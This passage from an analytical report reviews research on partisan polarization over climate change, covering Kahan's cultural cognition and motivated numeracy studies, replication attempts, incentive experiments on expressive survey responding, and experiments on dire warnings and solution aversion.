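| Danger | Test score | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists | Gap (points) |
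|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Low | 8.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Climate change | High | 8.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear power | Low | 7.7 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear power | High | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

(Gaps come from unrounded values.)

On climate change, the people who knew the least about science were already almost five points apart, and those who knew a lot were about one point further apart. This widening narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and adding it to the model raised the share of variation explained from 30 to 31 percent.

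A gap can widen even when knowledge moves everyone the same way, as with nuclear power. High scorers in both groups worried less about it than low scorers did, but the difference was about twice as large among hierarchical individualists.

Kahan and colleagues also tested the idea that people rely on their group's opinion only because they can't follow the evidence themselves. If that were true, the gap should be smaller among people who are good at following evidence, and it clearly wasn't. The survey is therefore much better evidence that general scientific knowledge fails to narrow the divide than that it widens it, although the paper's title emphasizes the widening with the phrase "polarizing impact".

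### The pattern in other surveys

The sociologist Lawrence Hamilton had reported a similar result in 2011, from surveys in New Hampshire and Michigan in which concern about climate change rose with education among Democrats but not among Republicans. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, call this a funnel pattern because the lines for the two sides spread apart as education increases.

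Drummond and Fischhoff used the General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans, to test whether political disagreement on six topics grows with education and scientific knowledge. They compared people by general education, by whether they had taken science courses, and by their scores on a science test. Conservatives and liberals disagreed about stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, and on each topic the gap was wider among the better educated or more knowledgeable by at least two of the three measures. Political views made little difference to opinions on nanotechnology and genetically modified foods, and education didn't change that. Disagreement seems to grow with education and knowledge only on topics that are already politically disputed.

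The climate result is the least certain of the four because it rests on 141 respondents, compared with 2,058 for evolution. Few people had answered all the relevant questions. The gap between liberals and conservatives widened with science courses and test scores, but not significantly with general education. It had no detectable relationship with knowledge of the polar regions, the survey's closest measure of climate knowledge, though the sample is too small to rule one out.

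Drummond and Fischhoff suggest two reasons for the funnel. Educated people may be better at motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. They may also be overconfident, feeling surer of their opinions on anything that sounds like a school subject, whether or not they know much about it, and so giving more extreme answers. Earlier studies had found the funnel among people who merely thought they knew a lot of science, which skill at reasoning can't easily explain.

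The Pew Research Center's 2026 figures also complicate the idea that clever people use their reasoning to dismiss unwelcome facts. In those figures, the gap between the parties widens with education only because educated Democrats are more likely than other Democrats to agree with climate scientists. Educated Republicans reject the scientists' finding no more often than other Republicans, though this leaves open why education hasn't made them more likely to accept it.

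### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

Surveys can't show whether reasoning itself pushes people apart, since people who score well on science tests differ from others in many ways. To test this with an experiment, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an imaginary study and asked what the results showed. Some people read that the study tested a new skin cream for rashes, and others read that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. The gun version looked like this.

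| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains that the right way to read this table is to compare fractions. Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75 percent) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (84 percent), so the ban worked in this imaginary study. Most people misread the table. They may compare the 223 cities with a ban where crime rose with the 75 where it fell, which ignores the cities without a ban. Or they may compare 223 with 107, which ignores that more than twice as many cities had a ban. Either mistake makes the ban appear to have backfired.

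Half of the people who saw the gun table got it with the column headings swapped, so that the same numbers showed the ban increasing crime. The researchers also swapped the headings for half of the people who saw the skin cream table. They chose the numbers so that both shortcuts always gave the wrong answer.

Fifty-nine percent of participants got the task wrong. When the table was about skin cream, party made no real difference and numeracy helped a great deal. About 75 percent of people in the top tenth for numeracy read that table correctly, but only 57 percent of the top tenth did when it was about guns. The next table compares highly numerate people (seven of nine numeracy questions right) with less numerate people (three right) who had the same politics. It shows how many percentage points more likely the highly numerate were to read the gun table correctly.

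| | When the correct answer suited their politics | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |

Numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer was one they liked, so the partisan gap was wider among more numerate people. Among people low in numeracy, partisans whose side the correct answer supported were 25 percentage points more likely to get it right than partisans on the other side. Among people high in numeracy, the gap was 45 points.

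Kahan and colleagues think the highly numerate made an effort only when the shortcut led to an unwelcome conclusion. They then did the division and found that the table supported the conclusion they preferred. When the shortcut led to a welcome conclusion, they stopped there and got the answer wrong, like almost everyone else.

The difference between 25 and 45 points is uncertain. The researchers put it at 20 points, give or take 16. Only about 110 participants scored seven or more on numeracy, and about half of them saw a gun table. If they were split evenly by party and by version of the table, each combination had about 14 highly numerate people. The statistical model also uses everyone else's answers, but it has very few highly numerate partisans on which to base its estimates for that group.

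### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate this experiment. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one successful replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies* disputes one early claim of failure, which came from a study of a method for reducing bias. Kahan and Peters argued that the failures might come from small samples of easily recruited volunteers who weren't typical Americans.

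Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans a version of the task about immigration. They reported reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but found that the most numerate people were no more polarized than others. Stagnaro and colleagues list this study as a failed replication, which is fair if the question is whether reasoning ability increases polarization.

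In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't pick a favorable method after seeing the data. They didn't reproduce the original finding, although Stagnaro and colleagues class the result as mixed.

Stagnaro and colleagues then tried to answer the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 adults through a panel that represents the American population. One of the original authors had confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough for the purpose. Each participant saw the original numbers attached to one of five disputed issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

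Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. So partisanship did affect how people read the numbers, as Kahan had claimed. But it affected the more numerate and the less numerate almost equally, and numeracy improved accuracy whether or not the answer suited people's politics.

On gun control alone, the result leaned the opposite way from the original. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the midpoint for numeracy and by 2 points among people above it. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and with five subjects, only about 470 people saw the gun table, compared with about 550 in the original experiment. The case against the original result therefore depends on all five subjects together. The tax results showed a hint of the pattern Kahan had found, but it wasn't significant either,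 and one such hint among five subjects could easily be chance.

The partisan bias doesn't appear on every disputed subject, either. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a similar task, with 1,114 participants, on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all four topics.

Studies of climate evidence matter more for this report than those about guns and taxes, but there are fewer of them. In the first study in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, people judged two invented studies and tended to favor the result that matched their attitude. More numerate people were better at telling the two results apart. The data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how strongly people's attitudes influenced their judgments.

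In *Polarized climate change beliefs* (2022), Fischer, Huff and Said tested whether scientific literacy makes people more biased in handling evidence about climate change. In a national American study, they looked at how people interpreted evidence and revised their beliefs as they received more of it. As in earlier research, opinion was most polarized among the most scientifically literate. But they found little support for the claim that literacy increases bias. This is probably the most useful single result on the question, because the same study found the correlation and tested its supposed cause.

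### How careful reasoners can move apart

If the scientifically literate don't reason in a more biased way, something else has to explain why they disagree more. In a 2019 article, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate fits another account equally well, in which people want the truth but disagree about which sources and kinds of evidence to believe. That could also explain why the two readers in the earlier example trusted the imaginary professor to different degrees after hearing his conclusion.

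Suppose Ruth and Carl each think there is a 50 percent chance that the climate is in serious danger. Then scientists issue a warning. Ruth thinks there is a 90 percent chance that scientists would issue it if the danger were real and a 10 percent chance if it weren't. Carl agrees about the 90 percent, but he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they would issue it even if the danger weren't real, perhaps because alarming results attract funding.

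Suppose there are 100 possible worlds, and the danger is real in 50 of them. Ruth expects scientists to issue the warning in 45 of the dangerous worlds and 5 of the safe ones. After hearing it, she should be 90 percent sure of the danger, because 45 of the 50 worlds with a warning are dangerous. Carl expects the warning in 45 dangerous worlds and 40 safe ones, so he should be 53 percent sure, because the danger is real in 45 of those 85.

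Ruth and Carl began in agreement, heard the same warning and followed the rules of probability exactly, and they are now 37 points apart. Suppose two other people, one with Ruth's opinion of scientists and one with Carl's, never follow the news. They haven't heard the warning, so they are both still at 50 percent. A pollster would find a wide gap between the informed pair and none between the uninformed pair, which is the funnel pattern.

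The example so far doesn't explain why some people become less worried as they learn more, since even Carl's estimate rose slightly. But informed people also hear from scientists who doubt the danger. Carl might think there is a 10 percent chance that a respected scientist would publicly dismiss the danger if it were real, and a 90 percent chance if it weren't. If he hears such a dismissal, his estimate should drop from 53 to 11 percent. Ruth might think a dismissal is likely either way, with an 80 percent chance if the danger is real and a 90 percent chance if it isn't, so her estimate would fall only from 90 to 89 percent. Their estimates are now 78 points apart, though they have heard the same two statements.

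The account doesn't explain where Carl's opinion of scientists came from. He may have good reasons for it, he may have picked it up from senators, radio hosts or friends, or he may have kept it because changing his mind would be awkward at work. In the last two cases, he is biased before he hears the warning, and reasoning carefully from that opinion leads him to a biased conclusion. The account is also hard to refute if researchers measure only what people finally believe, because some set of starting assumptions will fit almost any answer.

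### Making people think less

Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tried to separate the two accounts in a 2023 study. They asked people what they believed about climate change, then had them evaluate arguments for and against human-caused warming. They limited how much some participants could think by making them answer under time pressure while doing another mental task.

The researchers found that people given more chance to think judged the arguments more consistently with their prior beliefs about climate. Thinking didn't strengthen the effect of party once the researchers had taken those beliefs into account. This supports the view that people, whatever their party, use reasoning to fit new arguments to what they already believe. If they used it to defend their party, more chance to think should have divided them more sharply by party.

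Their method is stronger than comparing numerate people with innumerate ones, because the researchers decided who got extra time to think. But Kahan could still be right. A Republican's prior beliefs about climate may come from years of protecting his standing among other Republicans, in which case adjusting for those beliefs removes part of the effect Kahan describes. A few seconds of extra thought in an online experiment also cannot stand in for decades of reading and argument.

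Stagnaro and colleagues checked for something similar in the table experiment. People were about 6 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer matched what they already believed about the policy. After allowing for that, they were about 8 points more likely to do so when the answer suited their political identity. So prior beliefs and identity both seem to matter, and in that experiment neither mattered more for people who were good with numbers.

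### Knowledge or attention to politics?

The correlation still holds. Several surveys, including Fischer, Huff and Said's, have found the funnel, though it was small in the 2012 survey. The evidence that reasoning ability causes the divide to widen is much weaker. The experiment that seemed to show this effect was about guns and depended on few highly numerate people, and the larger test with a representative sample found no similar effect. Scientific education might still widen the divide, since no experiment could randomly assign people to twenty years of it.

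A plausible alternative is that people who score well on science tests also tend to follow politics, and so learn what their side is supposed to think. The 2012 regressions included worldview and test scores but not how closely respondents followed political news. Michael Tesler found that conservatives who took in more political news were more likely to doubt climate change, which fits this explanation.

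Tesler's evidence from the 1990s is harder to explain with Kahan's account. Being well informed moved conservatives closer to scientists' views before Republican leaders and commentators gave them a strong reason to disagree, and further away afterwards. If attention to politics explains why the partisan gap is wider among better-informed Americans, teaching Americans more physics and biology would probably do little to widen or narrow it.

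## Do people mean what they tell climate surveys?

All the explanations so far assume that a Republican who tells Gallup that the news exaggerates global warming really thinks so, and that a Democrat who says she will see a climate catastrophe expects one. Some respondents may instead give the answer that supports their side, which researchers call expressive responding.

Some partisans give wrong answers to factual questions when the right ones would credit the other party. Unemployment fell from 7.1 to 5.5 percent between 1980 and 1988, mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2013) reports that when a national survey asked about the change in 1988, over 80 percent of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did. In 1996, with Bill Clinton in office and the budget deficit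 shrinking fast, 39 percent of Democrats said the deficit had fallen, but only 25 percent of Republicans did. Those who answered wrongly may have missed the news, or they may have known it and not wanted to give the other side's president any credit.

### Paying people to be right

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by paying people for correct answers. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans say a statement is true, a gap of 40 points. The researchers ask a second, randomly chosen group the same question and promise two dollars for a correct answer. In that group, 66 percent of Democrats and 42 percent of Republicans say it is true, a gap of 24 points. The payment removed 16 of the 40 points, so researchers usually conclude that 40 percent of the original gap was expressive.

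That conclusion is shaky. Some of the people who changed their answers may have known the truth. Some may have had no idea, guessed in their party's favor when nothing was at stake, and guessed more carefully for money. Others may have worked out which answer the researchers would count as correct and given it without believing it. The remaining 24-point gap may also include insincere answers, since some people would give up two dollars to annoy a pollster.

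Prior and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on two national samples, 618 people just before the 2004 election and 1,511 in the spring of 2008. Each person answered five questions about economic conditions, such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. In 2004 some respondents could earn $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 a third of them could earn $2, and another third got only a message asking them to be as accurate as they could.

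George W. Bush was president in both years, so Democrats had a partisan reason to make the economy sound worse than it was. Without any incentive, 55 percent of Democrats' answers overstated the problems, compared with 42 percent of Republicans'. The money and the message each cut the party difference roughly in half. The message worked about as well as the money, which suggests that many people had been using the questions to give their opinion of Bush and stopped when told that wasn't the purpose. They probably weren't looking up the answers, because the time limits were tight and leaving out the slower responses hardly changed the results.

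In 2008, half of the respondents saw questions that named Bush. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how many percentage points more likely Democrats were than Republicans to overstate economic problems. The table combines the money and the message.

| | No incentive | Incentive | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question doesn't mention Bush | 16 | 5 | about two thirds |
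| Question mentions Bush | 22 | 16 | about a quarter |

Naming the president made the initial gap somewhat wider and much harder to shrink. The comparison is probably more informative about climate than the average result, because many people hear a question about global warming as political even if it doesn't name a politician.

The same experiment is also relevant to the funnel pattern, in which the best-informed Democrats and Republicans disagree most. Without an incentive, Democrats and Republicans who knew more about politics were further apart on the economy than those who knew less. With an incentive, the gap was about the same size at every level of knowledge. Well-informed partisans apparently knew enough to give a less partisan answer but didn't do so without an incentive. Some of the climate funnel could have the same cause, because knowledgeable people may be the quickest to recognize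 their side's answer. But the climate evidence concerns scientific rather than political knowledge, and Prior and colleagues asked about the economy, so this is only a possibility.

Researchers can learn more by also rewarding people for admitting ignorance. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid respondents for correct answers and for saying "don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 40 cents. Someone who thinks her party's favorite answer has a 70 percent chance of being right expects 70 cents from choosing it, so she does. Someone who thinks three answers are equally likely expects about 33 cents from guessing, so she is better off saying "don't know".

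Small payments of this sort sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". They also found that Americans often recognize how little they know. Much of the gap on such questions may therefore come from people with no firm belief, who pick the answer that flatters their party. These people aren't exactly lying, but they don't hold a view that would lead them to act.

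### Who decides the right answer on climate?

Paying people for correct answers is a harder way to study climate beliefs, because the two sides disagree about who should judge the answers. Carl, from the earlier example, thinks scientists would warn of danger whether or not it was real. If researchers offered him two dollars for correctly naming the main cause of global warming, he would probably say human activity, because he could guess which answer they counted as correct. If enough people like Carl took part, the partisan gap would shrink a great deal, even though their unpaid answers had been sincere.

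This is less of a problem with unemployment, where most people accept the government's figure as the standard. There are exceptions, such as Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, who suggested that President Obama's team had changed the numbers when the rate for September 2012 came out at 7.8 percent. Researchers could get around the problem by paying for correct predictions that can be checked against temperature readings, such as next year's average temperature. But those readings can't establish why the planet is warming, the factual question on which the parties disagree most.

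### What scientists think and what I think

Surveys can also ask people what scientists believe instead of what they believe themselves. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), Kahan argued that the two questions measure different things. His first example was evolution. Among people with average scores on a test of science comprehension, about 80 percent of the less religious agreed that humans developed from earlier species of animals, compared with about 30 percent of the more religious. When the statement began with "According to the theory of evolution", the difference disappeared. Religious respondents knew what the theory claims, but many didn't want to endorse it.

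Kahan then did something similar with climate in a national sample of about 2,000 adults in the spring of 2014. Among people to the left of the political average, 75 percent said that human activity was the main cause of warming, compared with 22 percent of people to the right of it. He also gave everyone a quiz in which most of the statements began with "Climate scientists believe that" or similar words, and the two sides gave much more similar answers. Most people knew that scientists attribute rising temperatures to carbon dioxide, and conservative Republicans were about as likely to know it as liberal Democrats. A conservative Republican with an average quiz score had a better than 70 percent chance of knowing that scientists expect warming to flood coasts.

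Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans also made the same mistakes. Among those with average quiz scores, about 80 percent of the Democrats and 70 percent of the Republicans wrongly thought that scientists expect global warming to cause more skin cancer. Only about 10 percent of each group knew that melting the ice at the North Pole wouldn't raise the sea, because that ice is already floating. People who accepted human-caused warming scored no better on the quiz than people who rejected it.

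Kahan concludes that a survey question about belief in climate change measures who people are, not what they know. As further evidence, he found that people's ratings of the risk from global warming correlated with their politics about as strongly as their party correlated with their ideology (0.65 and 0.64, ignoring the sign). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a deep and sincere disagreement between the parties would produce the same correlation.

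The quiz results are more interesting, but people could be answering those honestly too, since a person can know what climate scientists believe and think the scientists are wrong. Kahan doubts that many people are in that position, because surveys usually find that each side thinks the experts agree with it. But he also suspects that people answer those surveys out of loyalty, which would make the surveys poor evidence of what people think the experts believe.

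Liberals and conservatives made the same kind of mistake, tending to attribute almost any alarming claim about global warming to scientists. Kahan takes this as a sign that most people, including most conservatives, feel some dread about global warming. But we would also expect this from conservatives who think climate scientists are alarmists.

Kahan thinks the same person reasons one way when a question is about which side they are on and another way when it is about what to do. He isn't accusing anybody of lying to pollsters. His example is four counties in southeast Florida, where he found in a 2013 survey that residents were as polarized over climate change as other Americans. Yet they overwhelmingly agreed that local and state officials should help reduce the risk from rising seas, and Republican and Democratic officials had approved a joint plan with 110 measures. Kahan belonged to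 a research team that advised the counties on communication, so he had some stake in their success. Residents could be sincere on both questions, since a person can want a sea wall without thinking that human activity is making the sea rise.

### "Global warming" or "climate change"?

If small changes in wording move the answers a lot, many people probably don't have a settled view to report. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked Americans whether it was real, choosing between the two terms at random. Republicans were noticeably more likely to say yes to "climate change", while the wording made almost no difference to Democrats' answers. The partisan gap was therefore narrower with "climate change", the term Frank Luntz had preferred.

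The answer format also affects what people report, as the comparison of Gallup's and Pew's polls suggested. Those polls differ in several ways at once, but Matthew Motta and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of format in an experiment. They varied, for example, whether people could answer "don't know" and whether they chose between statements or said how far they agreed with one. The share of Americans who accepted human-caused climate change varied substantially with the format, and the share among Republicans varied even more.

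These results don't show that Republicans were insincere. "Global warming" and "climate change" differ slightly in meaning, and someone who has just shoveled snow might deny the first and accept the second. Another explanation, from John Zaller's model, is that each wording brings to mind different things people have heard. If so, a Republican who says yes to one question and no to the other is answering honestly both times, but a pollster who reports only one answer will make her sound surer than she is.

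### Buying a house near the sea

What people will pay for a house is a better test of sincerity than a two-dollar reward. Someone who calls climate change a hoax only to support his party should still want a discount on a house that rising seas are likely to flood, while someone who really believes it is a hoax should be willing to pay full price.

In *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?* (2020), Markus Baldauf, Lorenzo Garlappi and Constantine Yannelis found that homes projected to be underwater sold at a discount in areas where many residents believed in climate change, relative to similar homes in areas where fewer did. In *Partisan Residential Sorting on Climate Change Risk* (2022), Asaf Bernstein and colleagues found that Republicans were increasingly more likely than Democrats to own houses exposed to sea-level rise.

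These findings are hard to explain if people who tell pollsters they doubt climate change are mostly pretending, because few people would risk much of their savings to keep up a pretense. But the evidence is rough, because areas where people believe in climate change also differ from other areas in income, education and taste for the beach, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. Buyers who expect to sell within ten years may also care less about the sea than about what the next buyer will think. And the studies cover only whether people expect flooding, not whether they blame human activity for it.

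### How much of the gap is real?

In Prior and colleagues' results, payments removed about half of the partisan gap on average and about a quarter of it when the question named the president. If payments worked equally well on Gallup's 62-point gap over the cause of warming, between 31 and 45 points would remain. The higher figure seems more likely to me, because the climate question is so openly political and people have had far longer to form a view on it than on, say, the share of families who pay estate tax. Neither figure deserves much weight, though, because the economic questions had answers that both parties could accept, and even a perfect payment experiment on climate would still have the trouble with Carl.

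Most of the partisan divide in climate surveys is probably real, in that people on both sides would defend their answers and sometimes act on them. Answers given to show party loyalty probably widen the gap most on questions that sound like choosing a party, such as whether the news exaggerates climate change.

Insincere answers can also give Republicans who privately disagree with their party, and who take the polls at face value, another reason to keep quiet.

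## How do people react when warned of catastrophe?

If most of the partisan gap is real, catastrophe warnings may have helped to widen it. Some researchers think frightening people moves them to act, and others think it makes them feel helpless or stop listening. Either reaction could be stronger in one party. Experimenters can test this by showing a frightening message to some randomly chosen people and a milder one, or none, to the rest.

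### Fear and the belief in a just world

The best-known evidence that warnings backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011). Their explanation, which has little to do with party, is that many people want to believe the world is fair and orderly. A catastrophe that would ruin the innocent along with the guilty contradicts that belief, and one way to keep the belief is to decide that the catastrophe isn't coming.

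In their first experiment, the researchers measured the political attitudes of 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, along with their skepticism about global warming and how strongly they believed in a just world, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Students with a strong belief in a just world became more skeptical after a dire message that offered no solution, and less skeptical after one that did.

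In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change the belief itself. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 online volunteers unscrambled sentences presented as a word puzzle. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half on sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". They then answered questions about climate change. Feinberg and Willer reported that both experiments supported their account.

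Both samples were very small. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Dividing 97 students by message and by strength of belief leaves about 24 in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Climate messages rarely have effects that large. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, a message given to part of a sample of 10,527 people raised recipients' belief in climate change by at most 0.1 standard deviations, which would take about 1,600 people per group to detect. When a small study does find a significant effect, it is often an overestimate.

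Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and two colleagues described the original studies as underpowered, noted that public opinion had since shifted, and proposed replications with 6,860 people. The 2011 result is therefore plausible but has little evidence behind it. Even if it is right, dire messages would divide the parties only if Republicans believed in a just world more strongly than Democrats, or started out more skeptical.

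The opposite claim, that fear works, has had similar trouble. In a 2018 experiment, a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and become more willing to take part in activism. Three years later, in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample but could not reproduce those effects, according to *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's replication database.

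### "Crisis" and "emergency"

Some news organizations have replaced "climate change" with "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" to convey urgency. In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) tested whether the choice of term makes a difference. They showed 2,333 people fake Associated Press tweets, each with a headline, a picture and the opening of a story. Each tweet used one of the three terms and covered the effects of climate change, the response to it, or both.

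*What moves the climate communications needle* (Axios, 2021) reports that the choice of term in climate news had no effect on fear, hope, support for climate policy, intended political action or the belief that people can solve the problem together. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. The subject of the story mattered more. The New Statesman (2021) reports that news about the effects of climate change increased fear and weakened people's belief that they could do anything about it.

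Feldman and Hart also checked whether the effects depended on ideology. An earlier study in Taiwan had found that "crisis" backfired among people with a conservative outlook, but Grist reports that Feldman and Hart saw no such effect. This result is informative but not conclusive. About 780 people saw each term. If a third were conservative, about 260 conservatives saw each one, and the study could easily have missed a backlash smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. People also saw only a few posts, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of hearing the word "emergency" every week for years.

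The 27-country experiment tested two messages. One said that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and the other added that scientists also agree it is a crisis. Adding the claim about a crisis made no difference. Both messages worked somewhat better on right-leaning people, who had more misperceptions to correct. The participants were online volunteers, and right-leaning people in other countries may differ from Republicans. But if strong language reliably repelled the right, the experiment should have shown some sign of it.

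### Stating the worst case

Anyone warning about a tail risk has to mention the worst case and usually has to admit that nobody knows how likely it is. Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested how people respond to both, using a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a prediction about sea level over the next century. Half then also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways.

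| What scientists predicted | Change in the share with high trust in scientists, compared with the single estimate |
|---|---|
| A rise of about 4 feet | – |
| About 4 feet, with a worst case | No reliable change |
| About 4 feet, but as little as 1 foot or as much as 7 | Up 7.9 points |
| With the statement that storm surges are unpredictable | Down 4.9 points |

The result for the worst case alone comes from the abstract of *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019). In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe adds that people who read the full range also considered sea level rise a more serious problem.

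Mentioning the best case may help because it is a sign of honesty. Carl, who thinks scientists would warn of danger whether or not it was real, has no reason to expect an alarmist to volunteer that the sea might rise by only a foot. But this doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because the full range should then have helped most among people who distrust climate scientists, many of them Republicans, and Howe and colleagues found the same pattern regardless of party.

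That finding is tentative because the groups were small. The study divided participants into six groups of about 200, one for each combination of the three predictions with or without the storm surge statement. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is up to 10 points, and if a third of each group were Republicans, only about 65 Republicans read each combination. The study can rule out a large party difference but not a moderate one.

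The results are still awkward for anyone who argues from tail risk. Martin Weitzman's case for climate action depends on nobody being able to set narrow bounds on the possible damage. The storm surge statement made a similar point on a smaller scale, and it wiped out the trust gained by giving the full range. People seem to accept uncertainty more readily when it has clear limits, but uncertainty without clear limits is what makes the economic argument for caution so strong.

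### The gloomy message in 63 countries

The largest comparison of climate messages, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention, which the researchers call "doom and gloom" messaging, described the consequences of climate change to provoke fear and other negative emotions. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information on social media, and work on a tedious number-checking task. They had a real tree planted for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

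The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, far more than any other intervention, and it did so even among people who generally didn't believe in climate change. But it reduced the number of trees people planted. It also lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Participants agreed to share a fact about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions. The experiment therefore shows that alarmed people want to pass on climate information, but not that they would pass on the alarming message itself. Even so, a campaigner who judged messages by how often people shared something afterwards would have chosen the one that made doubters less willing to support climate policy.

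The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, which may explain the result, since participants probably had limited time for a survey. After adjusting for time, the researchers still found some of the reductions. They suggest that reminders of terrible consequences may make planting a tree seem futile, but they can't separate that effect from impatience.

The result on policy support matters most for the partisan gap, but Vlasceanu and colleagues reported it by prior belief, not by party. They estimated prior belief with a statistical model because they hadn't asked people about it beforehand. Americans with low or moderate belief are disproportionately Republican, so if the pattern holds in the United States, gloomy messages would reduce support for climate policy mainly among Republicans and widen the gap. The researchers offer a web tool that breaks the results down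 by country and ideology, but they caution that some of the subsamples are small.

*A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis*, a more recent experiment, did report results by party. It examined a 2024 scientists' report subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth". Some people read the original warning, and others read a version with added material meant to strengthen their sense that they could do something. The added material made Democrats more willing to act and gave them a greater sense of control, but it made no statistically significant difference among Republicans. The results for Democrats only just reached statistical significance, so this is modest evidence that hopeful additions mostly encourage people who are already worried.

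### Doubting the danger because of the remedy

A warning usually comes with a remedy, stated or implied. If the remedy is a carbon tax, someone who dislikes taxes has a reason to hope the danger isn't real. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay argued that this explains part of Republican skepticism about environmental science, and tested the idea in four studies.

In a Duke University study, Republicans favored free markets much more strongly than Democrats did. People who expected climate policies to hurt the economy were also more skeptical about climate change, but that correlation doesn't establish which opinion came first. So the researchers presented the same science with different remedies. When the remedy was friendly to free markets, 55 percent of Republicans agreed with the climate science, according to a blog post by the New England Skeptical Society. When it involved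 taxes or regulation, 22 percent agreed, according to IFLScience, a science news site. Campbell, one of the researchers, says in the university's release, *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

Liberals can do the same. In the fourth study, people read about violence by intruders and a remedy that suited either supporters or opponents of gun control. Supporters of gun control rated the violence as more serious when the remedy suited them, according to the New England Skeptical Society (2014). Supporters of gun rights tended to rate it as less serious with that remedy, though the difference was less clear.

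A proposed solution may be evidence about whoever is issuing the warning, so it can logically influence whether someone believes in the problem, although Campbell said it shouldn't. The scientists' warning moved Carl only from 50 to 53 percent sure of the danger, because he thought there was an 80 percent chance they would have issued it even if there were no danger. Suppose he thinks the same of people who want a carbon tax, but puts the chance of a false alarm from advocates of new technology at only 30 percent. The same warning from the technology advocates should leave him 75 percent sure. Carl may be wrong about these people, but the remedy has changed his mind without any wishful thinking. An experiment could test for this by having one body report the danger and an unrelated one propose the remedy.

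In a related experiment reported in 2015, Dan Kahan and his co-authors found that readers who were told about geoengineering were less divided over the evidence for climate change than readers who saw emissions limits presented as the remedy. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight back into space. According to Kahan's theory, emissions limits imply that industry has done wrong, whereas geoengineering suggests that human ingenuity can solve the problem, which hierarchical individualists would rather hear. Solution aversion predicts the same result, so the experiment supports both theories without showing which is right.

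People may also respond less to what a remedy is than to whose remedy it appears to be. In Van Boven and colleagues' experiment, Republicans' support for a carbon price depended much more on which party had proposed it than on the type of policy. Some of Campbell and Kay's participants may have taken a free-market remedy as a sign that their own side accepted the science. Neither experiment varied both the remedy and its sponsor while measuring belief in the danger.

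### From one disliked remedy to a lasting divide

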